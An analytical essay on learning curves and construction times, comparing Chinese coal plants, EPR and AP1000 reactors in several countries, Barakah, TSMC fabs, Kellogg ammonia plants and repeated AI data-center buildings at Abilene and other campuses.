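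Units of the same size could still use different technology. 赵 and 赵, in *火电结构优化和技术升级研究的回顾与展望*, reviewed the projects due to start between 2005 and 2007. The 600-megawatt class made up 58 percent of the capacity, but supercritical units of all sizes made up only about 30 percent and ultra-supercritical units 8 percent. A large share of the 600-megawatt units must therefore have used the older, subcritical technology. The Chinese government's *煤电节能减排升级与改造行动计划（2014—2020年）* (2014), an action plan for cleaner coal power, later required new coal projects, in principle, to use ultra-supercritical units of at least 600 megawatts.

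Regional design institutes do much of the work of an architect-engineer, and each can reuse its experience across several plants. The East China Electric Power Design Institute, for example, designed both the Lüsigang plant in Jiangsu, with 600-megawatt units, and the Caojing plant in Shanghai, with 1,000-megawatt units. Planners also compare projects with reference plants, usually a pair of standard-size units.

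Estimators price the work using national cost norms, corrected for local prices. In its update for 2021 prices, 电力工程造价与定额管理总站 (2022), the office that manages these norms, raised labor costs for building work by 10.25 percent in Beijing and 8.02 percent in Shanxi. Common norms make budgets easier to compare, but two plants may have similar budgets even if one contractor works much faster than the other, and the difference would appear only in the final accounts.

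### What changed from site to site

Two 1,000-megawatt plants with boilers from different makers need different steelwork, pipe routes and installation plans. China therefore has standard sizes and several families of equipment, rather than one standard design. Each maker's series is also only part of the national total. Shanghai, the maker with the most 1,000-megawatt boilers on order in 2008, had 36 of the 84.

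Owners could also mix suppliers. Yuhuan, on the coast of Zhejiang province, was the first Chinese plant with 1,000-megawatt ultra-supercritical boilers. The trade site Power Technology reports that Mitsubishi designed the boilers and built them with Harbin, while Siemens and Shanghai Electric supplied the turbines. An owner who chose a Shanghai boiler for the next plant would keep the same turbine design but lose some of the experience of fitting boiler and turbine together.

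Coal quality affects the mills, burners and emission controls. Plants burning hard-to-burn anthracite, for example, had a looser limit on nitrogen oxides than those burning ordinary bituminous coal. From 2004 new plants also had to remove sulfur from their exhaust gas unless their coal contained less than 0.7 percent sulfur, and large cities could set stricter limits. A plant burning low-sulfur coal could therefore leave out the large sulfur-removal system that an otherwise identical plant in another province needed.

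A plant with plenty of water can use it to condense its steam, while one in a dry region may have to use air, which requires different equipment and more coal. The 2014 rules allowed 282 grams of coal per kilowatt-hour for a water-cooled 1,000-megawatt unit and 299 for an air-cooled one. Foundations also vary by site, and a design institute can't reuse one designed for firm ground on soft coastal soil without changing it.

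### Costs fell most before the long series

Rawski found that the cost per kilowatt of new thermal plants fell by 38.4 percent between 1996 and 2004, while China's general index of investment costs rose by 12 percent. Plant costs then stayed roughly level until 2012 and declined slowly afterwards.

Plant costs that held level in yuan still represented some improvement, because other construction was becoming more expensive. Relative to the general index, plant costs fell by 45 percent from 1996 to 2004. If they then stayed exactly level in yuan, Rawski's figures imply a further relative fall of about 19 percent by 2012, which would mean the annual decline slowed from about 7 percent to less than 3 percent.

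Minchener dates the surge in advanced units to 2004 and after, when the fastest fall in costs was already over. This is evidence against crediting the standard supercritical unit with most of the saving. Some of the earlier fall may still reflect learning, because Chinese builders already had experience with smaller units, including nearly 300 of between 300 and 599 megawatts by 2000.

Other figures also suggest that costs had nearly stopped falling. China New Energy's *Construction Costs Fall for Thermal Power Facilities* (2012) reported the electricity regulator's averages for 2006 and 2010, and Climate Policy Initiative's *Slowing the Growth of Coal Power in China* (2015) used an estimate for 2012.

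| Year | Yuan per kilowatt | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3,815 | Average for thermal plants | China New Energy |
| 2007 | 3,507 | Two 600 MW supercritical units, without sulfur removal | Minchener |
| 2007 | 3,495 | Two 1,000 MW ultra-supercritical units, without sulfur removal | Minchener |
| 2010 | 3,745 | Average for thermal plants | China New Energy |
| 2012 | About 4,000 | Estimate for additional coal plants | Climate Policy Initiative |

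Only the regulator's two figures are directly comparable, and they show a fall of 1.8 percent in four years. Over that period, 1,000-megawatt units went from rare to common. Yuhuan's first two units started up in 2006, and by the end of 2010 China had 33 coal units of this class, 12 of them added that year, according to Electricity Forum's *China's power investment almost $107 billion*. The regulator's average covers all thermal plants, so savings on the newest units could have been larger.

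The reported cost of Yuhuan is doubtful. Power Technology gives 9.6 billion yuan for the plant, or 2,400 yuan per kilowatt if that covers all four units. This is almost a third less than Minchener's figure for two similar units, although Yuhuan was the pioneer. The total may leave out part of the plant, so it is a poor starting point for an experience curve.

### Other reasons for the savings

Rawski attributes the fall in costs to experience in making equipment and building plants, and compares it with the wartime gains in Liberty ship production. In later work on the ships, Thompson found that new equipment and lower ship quality explained some of those gains. Rawski doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of other changes in China.

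Larger units seem to have saved little at the upper end of the range. In Minchener's figures, a pair of 1,000-megawatt units cost only 0.3 percent less per kilowatt than a pair of 600-megawatt supercritical units. The larger pair also used more advanced steam technology, which may have hidden a saving from size. At 600 megawatts, moving from subcritical to supercritical steam raised the cost by 4 percent but reduced fuel use, so plants can improve even when construction costs stay flat.

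Replacing imports may have saved more, as it seems to have done for China's reactors. By the end of 2007 Chinese factories could supply 600-megawatt generators of Chinese design but still depended on foreign technology for 1,000-megawatt ones. Cheaper factory labor and better methods both lower the price the power company pays for equipment, but only the saving from better methods might recur with each doubling of output.

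Competition can reduce that price even if the factory's costs don't change. The three equipment groups competed for orders from five large state generating companies and many smaller buyers. Chinese output of coal-plant equipment fell from 96 gigawatts in 2006 to 76 in 2007. A manufacturer with idle workshops has a strong reason to accept a lower margin, and an analyst who sees only the contract price could mistake the discount for learning.

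China also had too many power stations by the mid-2010s. North China Electric Power University's *Study on Economics of Coal-fired Power Generation Projects in China* (2019) reports that the country added 52 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2015, although thermal generation fell by 2.3 percent. Rawski found that thermal plants ran for an average of only 4,165 hours in 2016. Companies kept building partly because grid operators gave new plants a share of the operating hours, even when older plants had capacity to spare. Steady orders kept crews and suppliers in practice, but a power company gained less from finishing a plant early if it then stood idle for half the year.

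### American coal plants

In the United States, coal plants became more expensive to build even as builders gained experience. Joskow and Rose (1985), in *The Effects of Technological Change, Experience, and Environmental Regulation on the Construction Cost of Coal-Burning Generating Units*, separated the effects of experience from those of unit size, steam technology and pollution controls, and found signs of learning among both utilities and architect-engineers. But real costs rose from the late 1960s by more than new environmental equipment could explain, so an experienced firm could build for less than a novice in the same year and still pay more than it had ten years earlier.

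*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2011) traces American costs back to 1882. Construction costs fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then leveled off. Builders' total experience grew throughout, so a single experience curve can't describe all three periods.

McNerney and his co-authors also broke down the cost of electricity. Coal prices fluctuate but don't fall in the long run, so fuel limits how far that cost can drop, even if a Chinese power company halves its construction cost.

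If experience stays mainly within firms, the American findings support China's practice of giving repeat work to the same designers and manufacturers. They don't prove that this practice lowered China's costs, because Chinese builders also had cheaper labor and started from foreign designs that other companies had already tested.

### Recent estimates of learning

The clearest estimate of learning in Chinese coal plants concerns fuel use. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) used data from 2000 to 2017 to separate the experience of equipment manufacturers from that of plant operators. They estimated that coal use per kilowatt-hour fell by 1.1 to 1.8 percent with each doubling of manufacturing experience and by 1.7 to 2.1 percent with each doubling of operating experience. A unit that burns 300 grams per kilowatt-hour would save about 3 to 6 grams from one doubling of either kind.

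Together, the two kinds of learning explained 26 percent of the fall in national average coal use. Other changes, such as closing small plants and building more efficient new ones, presumably explain much of the rest. Crediting the whole improvement to experience would have made the estimated learning rates far too high, and the same mistake is easy to make with construction costs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Cost outlook of coal power with CCS and BECCS*, published a forecast in 2026 that uses learning rates for parts of a plant. It concerns coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide, some of which also burn plant material. China has few of these plants, so the forecasters can't fit a curve to their costs. Instead they add up a curve for each component, which in simplified form gives:

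C(X) = C₁ × (X/X₀)^(−b₁) + C₂ × (X/X₀)^(−b₂) + …

C₁ and C₂ are the starting costs of the components, X is cumulative experience with the whole plant and X₀ is the starting value of X. Each component has its own exponent, so the cost of a mature boiler can fall slowly while that of newer capture equipment falls quickly. Wang and colleagues then add efficiency gains, which account for 30 to 67 percent of the forecast savings.

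The method is reasonable for equipment that hardly exists yet, but it assumes the learning that a study of repeated plants would have to measure. It also leaves out learning that carries over from one component to another. It estimates the future cost of electricity, including fuel, but not how quickly a crew could build the next plant.

### Construction times

None of these studies isolates the effect of repetition on construction time. Published accounts of individual plants often give only the date a unit entered service. At Yuhuan, units 1 and 2 started up in 2006 and units 3 and 4 in 2007. The American company Emerson won the contract for the control system in April 2005, so the first two units were running at most 20 months later. That interval is not a construction time, because site works may have begun well before the contract.

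Lüsigang brought three 600-megawatt units into service in March 2010: unit 2 on the 6th, unit 1 on the 14th and unit 3 on the 31st, according to Electricity Forum's *Two large coal plants begin operations in China*. The design institute called this a national record. It shows that the owner could test three units almost at once, but it does not show that crews had learned to build each one faster. Unit 3 entered service only 25 days after unit 2, so crews could apply few lessons from starting up one to the other.

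The two 1,000-megawatt units at Caojing entered service in January and April 2010, about 29 and 32 months after the design institute signed its survey and engineering contract in August 2007. If site works started after that, construction took less time. Chinese reactors usually take five to six years to build.

Enerdata's *China begins construction of two 1 GW USC coal-fired power units* reports that work has started on two more units at the Shanwei plant in Guangdong, with operation planned for 2025. The announcement cites figures for the end of 2023, so the owner seems to have allowed no more than about two years for construction. The plant already has two 600-megawatt units from 2008 and two 660-megawatt units from 2010 and 2011, so the new 1,000-megawatt units are the owner's second change of size there.

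The Shanwei schedule and the Caojing dates don't establish that construction became faster. The Shanwei schedule is a plan, the Caojing dates include design work, and both fit either a steady construction time of about two years or a modest improvement. The research groups CREA and Global Energy Monitor report that China commissioned a record amount of coal capacity in 2025. Companies that start more plants will finish more even if each takes as long as before, so the record doesn't mean that building got faster. Actual start and completion dates for the units of 2025 and 2026 would be needed to tell whether they were built faster than those of 2010.

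Official start dates would also need checking. Minchener reports that Chinese auditors found about 100 large projects that the five main generating companies had begun without the required approval. Rawski describes another case, in which the government of Inner Mongolia concealed the construction of major power plants. If a company records the approval date as the start date for a plant that is already half built, the recorded construction time will be much too short.

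With reliable dates, China's coal units could show whether construction time keeps falling or approaches a floor. A series of eight plants is too short to show this. In the 36-month example, the version of DeJong's curve that stays close to Wright's for eight plants has a floor of 18 months. By the 512th plant, it gives 19.7 months and Wright's curve gives 13.9. If construction times vary randomly by about 10 percent between plants, the average of ten plants that late in the series would be enough to tell the curves apart. An analyst would still have to allow for changes in size, steam technology and pollution controls, or compare only units of one size from one maker, which would shorten the series considerably.

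## Moving a proven design to a new country

China's large coal units began as licensed foreign designs. An owner can also import a whole plant design and its original suppliers, hoping to benefit from experience gained elsewhere. But construction time can still vary widely between countries. One reactor model took about nine years to build in China and seventeen in France.

### What has to change

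Safety regulators usually specify what a plant must achieve and let the designer choose how. Finland requires a reactor to be able to cool its molten core after a severe accident, and to have an outer building that catches any leaks from the inner one. Korea's APR1400 has neither an outer containment nor a core catcher, which holds and cools molten fuel. The Korean designers added both to the APR1000, a smaller model for Europe. Heikkilä (2025), in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, estimates that the two additions explain much of the APR1000's higher overnight cost per kilowatt.

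The power supply affects the plant's large rotating machines. The speed of a generator, in turns per minute, is:

N = 120 × f / p

Here f is the grid frequency and p the number of magnetic poles. A four-pole generator turns at 1,800 revolutions per minute in Korea and the United States, which use 60 hertz, and at 1,500 in China, Europe and the Gulf, which use 50. The turbine that drives it has to change too. A 60-hertz cooling pump on a 50-hertz grid would turn a sixth slower, move about a sixth less water and produce about 31 percent less pressure, so the designer has to choose another pump or add a frequency converter.

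Climate and ground conditions matter as much when a design moves abroad as when it moves between two sites at home. The Persian Gulf is far warmer in summer than the sea off Korea, so a reactor on the Gulf coast needs larger heat exchangers and more cooling water, and produces slightly less electricity.

The new country may also lack the cranes and heavy trucks the original builders relied on. In the 1970s a Chinese crew had to move a 340-ton ammonia converter from Shanghai to Chengdu. *How China Has Developed Its Ability of Building Nitrogenous Fertilizer Plants* (Han, 1982) reports that they took it up the Yangtze by barge, then moved it to a trailer and finally to a train.

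Working hours, wages and qualifications also differ between countries. An experienced reactor welder may have to pass new tests before working in another country, and local rules or unions may not allow the night shifts a manager had planned.

### The EPR in four countries

The EPR is a reactor of about 1,650 megawatts, designed by Framatome and the German company Siemens. The times in the table run from first concrete to grid connection, based on dates the owners announced.

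| Reactor | First concrete | Planned years | Grid connection | Actual years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | Aug 2005 | About 4 | Mar 2022 | 16.6 |
| Flamanville 3, France | Dec 2007 | About 4.5 | Dec 2024 | 17.0 |
| Taishan 1, China | Nov 2009 | About 4 | Jun 2018 | 8.6 |
| Taishan 2, China | Apr 2010 | About 4.5 | Jun 2019 | 9.2 |
| Hinkley Point C 1, Britain | Dec 2018 | 7 | Expected 2030 | 11 to 12 |

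Construction of the first two EPRs, Olkiluoto and Flamanville, began before their designs were finished. Taishan's builders started later and could avoid some of the Europeans' mistakes, especially since EDF, Flamanville's owner, held 30 percent of the project. They also had crews and suppliers who were already working on more than a dozen other Chinese reactors. Still, the unfamiliar design slowed even these crews, and Taishan took about three years longer than most Chinese reactors.

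Heikkilä modeled Taishan and Hinkley with a cost-estimating program. Her estimate for Hinkley was much higher, largely because labor and materials cost more in Britain. Taishan's more dependable supply chains shortened its schedule. The program scales American plant data last published in 1986, so these results are less reliable than the two projects' accounts would be.

In January 2024 Stuart Crooks, EDF's managing director for Hinkley, told staff that British regulations had required 7,000 substantial design changes, with 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. In the best-known change, the designers added a simpler backup control system that doesn't depend on software. British regulators had worried that one software fault could disable both the normal controls and the computers that shut the reactor down, and Finnish regulators had similar concerns.

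The count of 7,000 changes comes from a company explaining its own delays, and it doesn't show how much time each change added. Heikkilä's list of differences between Hinkley and Taishan includes thicker foundations, a different double containment and a second control system, but also a large sea wall and different cooling tunnels. The sea wall and tunnels depend at least partly on the coast, so a builder might have needed them under any regulator.

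### Hinkley's second reactor

Hinkley Point C's second reactor is a copy of the first on the same site, so the country and regulator are the same. In World Nuclear News' *Major lift completed at second Hinkley Point C unit*, EDF reported that placing the first steel ring of the second reactor building took 25 percent less time than it did on the first. The company has since claimed gains of 20 to 30 percent for the second unit's construction in general.

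The main dates don't show a gain of that size. Crews lifted the dome onto unit 1 in December 2023, 60 months after first concrete. They started unit 2 a year after unit 1 and lifted its dome in July 2025 (EDF, 2026), 67 months after its first concrete. As in Korea's pairs, the second reactor may have had to wait for people and cranes that were busy on the first. The pandemic also affected the comparison, because it began more than a year into normal work on unit 1 but only about three months into work on unit 2. In the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report*, Hinkley's delivery director said that the workforce on site fell to around 1,500 at one point and that the pandemic alone had delayed the project by more than 12 months.

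Much of the remaining delay at Hinkley Point C comes from installing pipes, cables and equipment. When EDF moved unit 1's opening from 2025 to 2027, its review didn't cover the schedule for this work or for final testing, according to Nuclear News' *U.K.'s Hinkley Point C hit with further delay* (2022). EDF postponed the opening again in 2024. *Hinkley Point C faces further delays as costs continue to mount*, from the IET, a British engineers' institution, attributes the latest delay, to 2030, to low productivity in this work. EDF says installation rates on unit 1 doubled in the last quarter of 2025.

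The IET expects unit 2 to start about a year after unit 1. Their first concrete was also poured about a year apart, so on that schedule the second reactor will take as long to build as the first. The cost estimate for the pair has risen from £18 billion in 2016 to £35 billion in 2015 prices, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the gains on individual tasks are real, they may have kept the second reactor from falling further behind, or saved labor without saving time.

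### The AP1000 in China and the United States

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 in the United States, but Chinese companies started building it four years before American ones.

| Reactor | First concrete | Grid connection | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1, China | Apr 2009 | Jun 2018 | 110 |
| Haiyang 1, China | Sep 2009 | Aug 2018 | 107 |
| Sanmen 2, China | Dec 2009 | Aug 2018 | 104 |
| Haiyang 2, China | Jun 2010 | Oct 2018 | 100 |
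| Vogtle 3, United States | Mar 2013 | Apr 2023 | 121 |
| Vogtle 4, United States | Nov 2013 | Mar 2024 | 124 |

The Chinese construction times fall steadily from 110 months to 100 because the reactors that started later spent less time waiting out a shared delay. All four had to wait for the American manufacturer to correct faults in a new type of coolant pump, and for regulators to accept the first tests of the design. They started over a period of 14 months but connected to the grid within four months of each other. An analyst who fitted Wright's formula to these four times would mistake the delay for a learning rate of about 4 percent.

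Vogtle gained little from starting after Sanmen. Work there began 47 months after work on Sanmen 1, but Sanmen 1 didn't start up until five years later, so Vogtle's builders had to plan most of their work without knowing how the design would perform in testing. The American version also differed from the Chinese one, because the NRC began requiring new plants to withstand the impact of a large aircraft after the Chinese had ordered their reactors, and Westinghouse redesigned the outer shield building. In 2017 Westinghouse went bankrupt, and Vogtle's owner had to take over a project that was far from finished.

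The Chinese AP1000s took an average of 105 months, 14 percent less than the pair at Vogtle. The EPRs at Taishan took little more than half as long as those in Finland and France. If Chinese crews and suppliers were faster at everything, the two gaps should be more alike. The AP1000's pumps probably account for some of the difference, because only one foreign company could supply them and the Chinese builders could not make up for that.

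### Barakah

At Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, KEPCO built four APR1400s with largely the same designers and manufacturers as in Korea. The UAE had no nuclear industry. Its regulator drew on the Korean regulator's review of the reference plant, Saeul 1 and 2, and concentrated on how Barakah differed from it.

| Unit | First concrete | Grid connection | Commercial operation | Months to grid | Months to commercial operation |
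|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah 1 | Jul 2012 | Aug 2020 | Apr 2021 | 97 | 105 |
| Barakah 2 | Apr 2013 | Sep 2021 | Mar 2022 | 101 | 107 |
| Barakah 3 | Sep 2014 | Oct 2022 | Feb 2023 | 97 | 101 |
| Barakah 4 | Jul 2015 | Mar 2024 | Sep 2024 | 104 | 110 |

The four reactors took an average of 106 months to reach commercial operation, compared with 109 for the first APR1400 pair in Korea and 127 for the second. The move abroad does not seem to have slowed KEPCO overall, although the builders had to adapt the plant to a 50-hertz grid and warm seawater, and house thousands of foreign workers in the desert.

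Barakah started 45 months after Saeul 1, so its builders began with settled drawings, qualified suppliers and supervisors who had already built the same structures. They finished Barakah 1 in March 2018, 68 months after first concrete. Saeul 1 had taken longer than that to go from first concrete to the end of its cable replacement.

The reference plant was less useful for testing and operation. The UAE had expected Saeul 1 to be running well before Barakah 1, so that operators could learn from it, but the cable fraud delayed it until December 2016. Barakah's owner also had to create an operating company, hire staff from many countries and train them to a standard the new regulator would accept. The regulator didn't license unit 1 until February 2020, almost two years after the builders had finished. Without that wait, the reactor might have reached the grid in a little over six years, about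 as long as Chinese builders take with a familiar design.

Repetition didn't shorten the total time at Barakah either, since unit 4 took longer than unit 1. The first three reactors reached the grid 13 months apart and the fourth followed 17 months later, even though the gaps between their construction starts ranged from 9 to 17 months. Having the same specialists test one reactor after another could explain this regular pace. Builders also had to repair voids in the concrete of units 2 and 3.

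### TSMC in Arizona and Kumamoto

A chip factory needs no nuclear license, and its owner usually brings a process that already works at home. TSMC took about 27 months to go from starting construction to volume production at its first factory for 5-nanometer chips, in Tainan. It started building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and began volume production there about 43 months later, using an improved version of the same process. Its first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months, from April 2022 to December 2024.

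In Arizona, TSMC planned to begin production in 2024, but in July 2023 it moved the date to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the machines. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, and local building unions objected. In the end, production started in the last quarter of 2024. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in January 2025 that every step had needed a permit and that the project had taken at least twice as long as in Taiwan. By his account, the company spent $35 million helping to draw up about 18,000 rules, because the local authorities had none for such a factory. It also shipped sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona, because local supplies cost too much.

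In Kumamoto, the contractor's crews worked around the clock and finished the building in less than two years. The region already had many chip factories and suppliers, including those of Sony, TSMC's partner in the project. But the fab makes older kinds of chips, which require fewer advanced machines, so its location in Japan can't be the only reason it was built faster than the one in Arizona.

When TSMC moved production to Arizona, yield held up better than the construction schedule. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said that the share of good chips there was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. This is the company's own figure, from early production. A new fab should do well with new machines and well-understood recipes, and factories in Taiwan had by then been making this generation of chips for more than four years. Still,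 TSMC evidently managed to transfer its process to a workforce that was partly new to the industry.

TSMC told investors in January 2026 that it had finished construction of its second Arizona fab and would start installing machines that year, with production planned for the second half of 2027. This fab will only partly repeat the first because it will use a 3-nanometer process. The second Kumamoto fab will differ even more from its predecessor. In February Wei told Japan's prime minister that TSMC now wanted to make 3-nanometer chips there too, several generations ahead of the chips made at the first Kumamoto fab.

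### Kellogg's ammonia plants

In 1973 China ordered eight nearly identical plants from the American engineering company M. W. Kellogg to make ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertilizer. Each plant could make 1,000 tons a day. A company newsletter in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Pullman-Kellogg (1)* valued the contracts at more than $200 million. Kellogg was then finishing a plant of the same size in Oklahoma, and it completed another in India in 1975.

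The Chinese bought most of the equipment in the United States, so the parts hardest to make came from factories that already had experience making them. Chinese organizations planned the sites, designed the units that turn ammonia into fertilizer and built the plants, with only a few foreign experts on site. Kellogg kept a construction liaison team in Beijing, and the team's manager appears in the company's 1976 correspondence in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Pullman-Kellogg (2)*.

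Han, chief engineer of the state company that built such plants, said large ones took two or three years to build. Pipework made up about 40 percent of the labor, and crews assembled almost a third of the pipes on the ground before lifting them into place. The reformer, the furnace where natural gas reacts with steam, had taken seven to nine months to build, and crews cut this to six by planning the work around it.

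According to Wang (2004), China had already built ammonia plants with British and Italian technology, finished in 1966 and 1970, and building such plants trained many technical staff. Liu (1982), in *The Chemical Fertilizer Industry in China*, writes that operators usually practiced for more than six months in a running plant of the same type and had to pass an assessment before working alone. One of the large plants, in Sichuan, later ran for 379 days without stopping.

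Han and Liu were officials describing their own industry's success at a United Nations conference, and neither gives dates for individual plants. The CIA was less exact but had no reason to flatter China. Its report *China* says that all 13 large fertilizer plants ordered in 1972 and 1973, including Kellogg's eight, began operating after 1976. They therefore took at least three years from contract to operation, which is compatible with Han's two or three years of construction. Without separate dates for each plant, nobody can tell whether Kellogg's eighth was built faster than its first.

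Kellogg later built a larger ammonia plant in Trinidad in less than 27 months from signing the contract, mostly with local workers, according to Chemical Online's *KAAP Ammonia Plant In Trinidad Completes Performance Review* (1998). Trinidad already had an ammonia industry, and this plant used a newer process, so repetition alone doesn't explain the shorter time.

### Are first projects slow anywhere?

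There is good evidence that the first plant of a kind is slow in any country, as defenders of slow projects abroad often argue. Flamanville 3 took even longer than Olkiluoto 3, although EDF was building in its own country under its own regulator. In Heikkilä's figures, the first APR1400s, a Korean design built in Korea, overran their planned time by 80 percent, as did the reactors at Sanmen in China, whose American design was also new.

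The reply fits Hinkley less well, since it is the fifth EPR to start construction and EDF expects it to take at least two years longer than Taishan 1. The design was no longer new, but much of it had changed for Britain, which had not completed a reactor since Sizewell B in 1995. Vogtle's builders also had little recent experience, while Taishan's and Barakah's had plenty. Recent experience of building similar plants seems to matter more than whether the design comes from abroad, although the evidence comes from a handful of projects that also differ in wages, politics and the power of their regulators.

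The design's maturity also matters. Kellogg's plants and TSMC's process were already working elsewhere when the copies began. No AP1000 was yet running when China started building its own, and experienced Chinese builders still needed almost nine years. Barakah was in between, with a finished design but no running reference plant.

A project that starts well can still be delayed in its last stages. Hinkley lost time fitting pipes and cables, Arizona installing machines, and Barakah preparing its operators. A foreign builder can bring drawings and supervisors, but it still needs many local electricians and pipefitters, and the owner needs operators the local regulator will accept. China's fertilizer industry trained both groups in advance, partly by sending future operators to work in plants already running.

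## Data centers and factories built in series from one template

A company that builds a plant abroad has to deal with new rules, crews and suppliers. Data-center operators avoid much of this by putting up several buildings of one design side by side. Meta's data-center regions usually have five or more identical buildings in one place (Meta, 2025). If repetition shortens construction on any large project, it should do so on such a campus.

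### How a template works

The racks of computers in a data center turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the designer decides how much power each hall will have and provides enough cooling to remove the same amount of heat. The builder then repeats that block of power and cooling. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) describes buildings with 30 megawatts for servers, divided into twelve blocks of 2.5 megawatts. The region can lose one block without interrupting its services.

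Microsoft's Fairwater template covers a whole site. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, each site has a building for GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), one for other computers, and a cooling plant. The GPU building has two floors because stacking the racks shortens the cables between them, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025).

Factories assemble much of the electrical and cooling equipment into units that site crews only have to connect. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Adds Gen 4 Datacenters for Cloud Computing* (2008) describes Microsoft's plan to stop designing data centers individually and deliver them by truck as modules, which one of its managers compared to Henry Ford's production line. Microsoft later gave up its containers. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Moves Away from Data Center Containers* reports that the company had to lease space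 from other owners to grow fast enough, and wanted one design that would fit both its own buildings and the leased ones.

A fixed block also lets the operator order equipment before choosing a site, because every site will need the same switchgear and chillers. EdgeConneX, a data-center operator, says it makes global purchase agreements for equipment with long delivery times, and reserves land and grid power in advance. A generator still takes as long to make, but the wait no longer falls within the construction period. The operator takes the risk that the design will change before the equipment arrives.

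Commissioning usually follows a fixed sequence too. Engineers test each machine at the factory, inspect it after delivery, start it up on its own and then test each system under load, using heaters in place of the computers. Finally, they run everything together and cut the power to see whether the backup takes over. Microsoft built a software tool, Compass, that shows staff what they must complete before moving to the next phase.

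### Eight buildings in Abilene

The best record of repeated buildings comes from Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is building eight data centers for Oracle and OpenAI. *Inside Stargate AI's massive Texas data center campus* (2025) calls the buildings near-identical. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large AI data centers, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* when each one became operational, using satellite images, company statements and filings. The table's start date for the first two buildings also comes from Epoch AI, and the date for the other six from Crusoe, which announced that work on them began in March 2025.

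| Building | Start | Operational | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 |
| 2 | May 2024 | Dec 2025 | 19 |
| 3 and 4 | Mar 2025 | May 2026 (estimate) | 14 |
| 5 and 6 | Mar 2025 | By Sep 2026 | 18 |
| 7 and 8 | Mar 2025 | Nov 2026 (forecast) | 20 |

The first two buildings took an average of about 17 months, and the other six are forecast to average about the same. Crusoe would then have built three times as much in the same time, but it could have done that by using more crews at once rather than faster ones.

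The estimated date for buildings 3 and 4 relies partly on the pace of earlier buildings, so it can't show whether the later ones were faster. Oracle said on April 22, 2026, that 200 megawatts were in operation, which matches two buildings. Epoch AI added a month to that date, and noted that this would give buildings 3 and 4 about the same 16 months from land clearing as building 1. On September 10 Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, so buildings 3 to 6 took between 13 and 18 months. The remaining two had by then already taken longer than building 1.

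The first pair also had an advantage in power supply, because a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, was large enough for both buildings. The other six depended on a new one-gigawatt substation, which still looked unfinished in January 2026. Crews may have worked faster on the later buildings and then had to wait for electricity. Epoch AI assigns each building the same cost, 3.9 billion dollars, so its figures can't show whether the later ones were cheaper.

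About 20 kilometers away, another developer, Vantage, is building ten data centers for the same customers. According to state filings cited in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, the first building is due to be completed in February 2027, 18 months after land clearing, and Epoch AI allows another six months before it is operational. Crusoe's first building took 16 months in all. Vantage's schedule shows no sign that it has benefited from Crusoe's experience, though its buildings are about a third larger by power and its dates are only plans.

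### The same buildings, different dates

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, had 16 buildings of about 57 megawatts each running by the spring of 2026. That many buildings should make it an even better test of repetition, but sources disagree about how long even the first seven took. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that land clearing began in February 2024 and that the seven were operational in June 2025, more than 16 months later. The choice of start and end points changes the measured construction time more than any plausible learning rate would.

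Many of the dates also rest on rules of thumb. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building becomes operational 150 days after its roof is finished, unless power or cooling is clearly missing. For New Carlisle's next 14 buildings, it forecasts 22 months from visible foundations to operation, because the first 16 took that long. These are reasonable ways to estimate computing capacity, but they assume that builders don't get faster.

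Microsoft's two Fairwater sites can't settle the question either. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the site near Atlanta as the second in the family, with the same architecture and design as the Wisconsin site. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, land clearing there began in April 2023 and the first two buildings were operational 30 months later, in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives 33 months for the first Wisconsin building, from July 2023 to April 2026. The Atlanta site therefore started and finished first, and QTS built it with Microsoft as the tenant. The Wisconsin end date is also uncertain, because Oladimeji (2026) reports that Microsoft didn't confirm full operation until June 23.

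SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, claims that builders now finish the largest campuses as fast as midsize ones, and that the median project takes five months less than older models predict. It credits factory-built power units and precast concrete. This may be right, but SynMax compared many builders and designs, so its figures don't measure what one builder gains from repeating one template. The figures also cover only the time after construction begins, not any earlier wait for power.

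### Tents that wait for power

Meta provides the clearest sign that later copies can go up faster. At its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, it has added rows of large tents to its ordinary buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* shows that Meta started clearing land for five tents around June 2025 and had roofs on all of them by mid-January 2026. It had begun another row beside them by March, and five of the six new tents had roofs by mid-May. The later row seems to have taken two to four months, compared with up to seven and a half for the earlier one. The real gain may be smaller, because crews could have prepared the ground for the second row while working on the first.

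The faster construction may not bring the computers into use any sooner. By late August 2026 both rows looked complete, but neither had power from the gas plants that Meta needs to run them. Epoch AI expects the first six northern tents to start in November 2026 and the other six in July 2028, when their power plant is due, though it calls the later date a conservative estimate.

A template can include the substation and the generators, but repeating it doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection or a turbine. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, which can take two years or more. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines for Abilene in December 2024 and 19 more the following June, and had 360 megawatts of generation ready in January 2026. Crusoe had started arranging its own power supply before it began most of the buildings that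 would use it.

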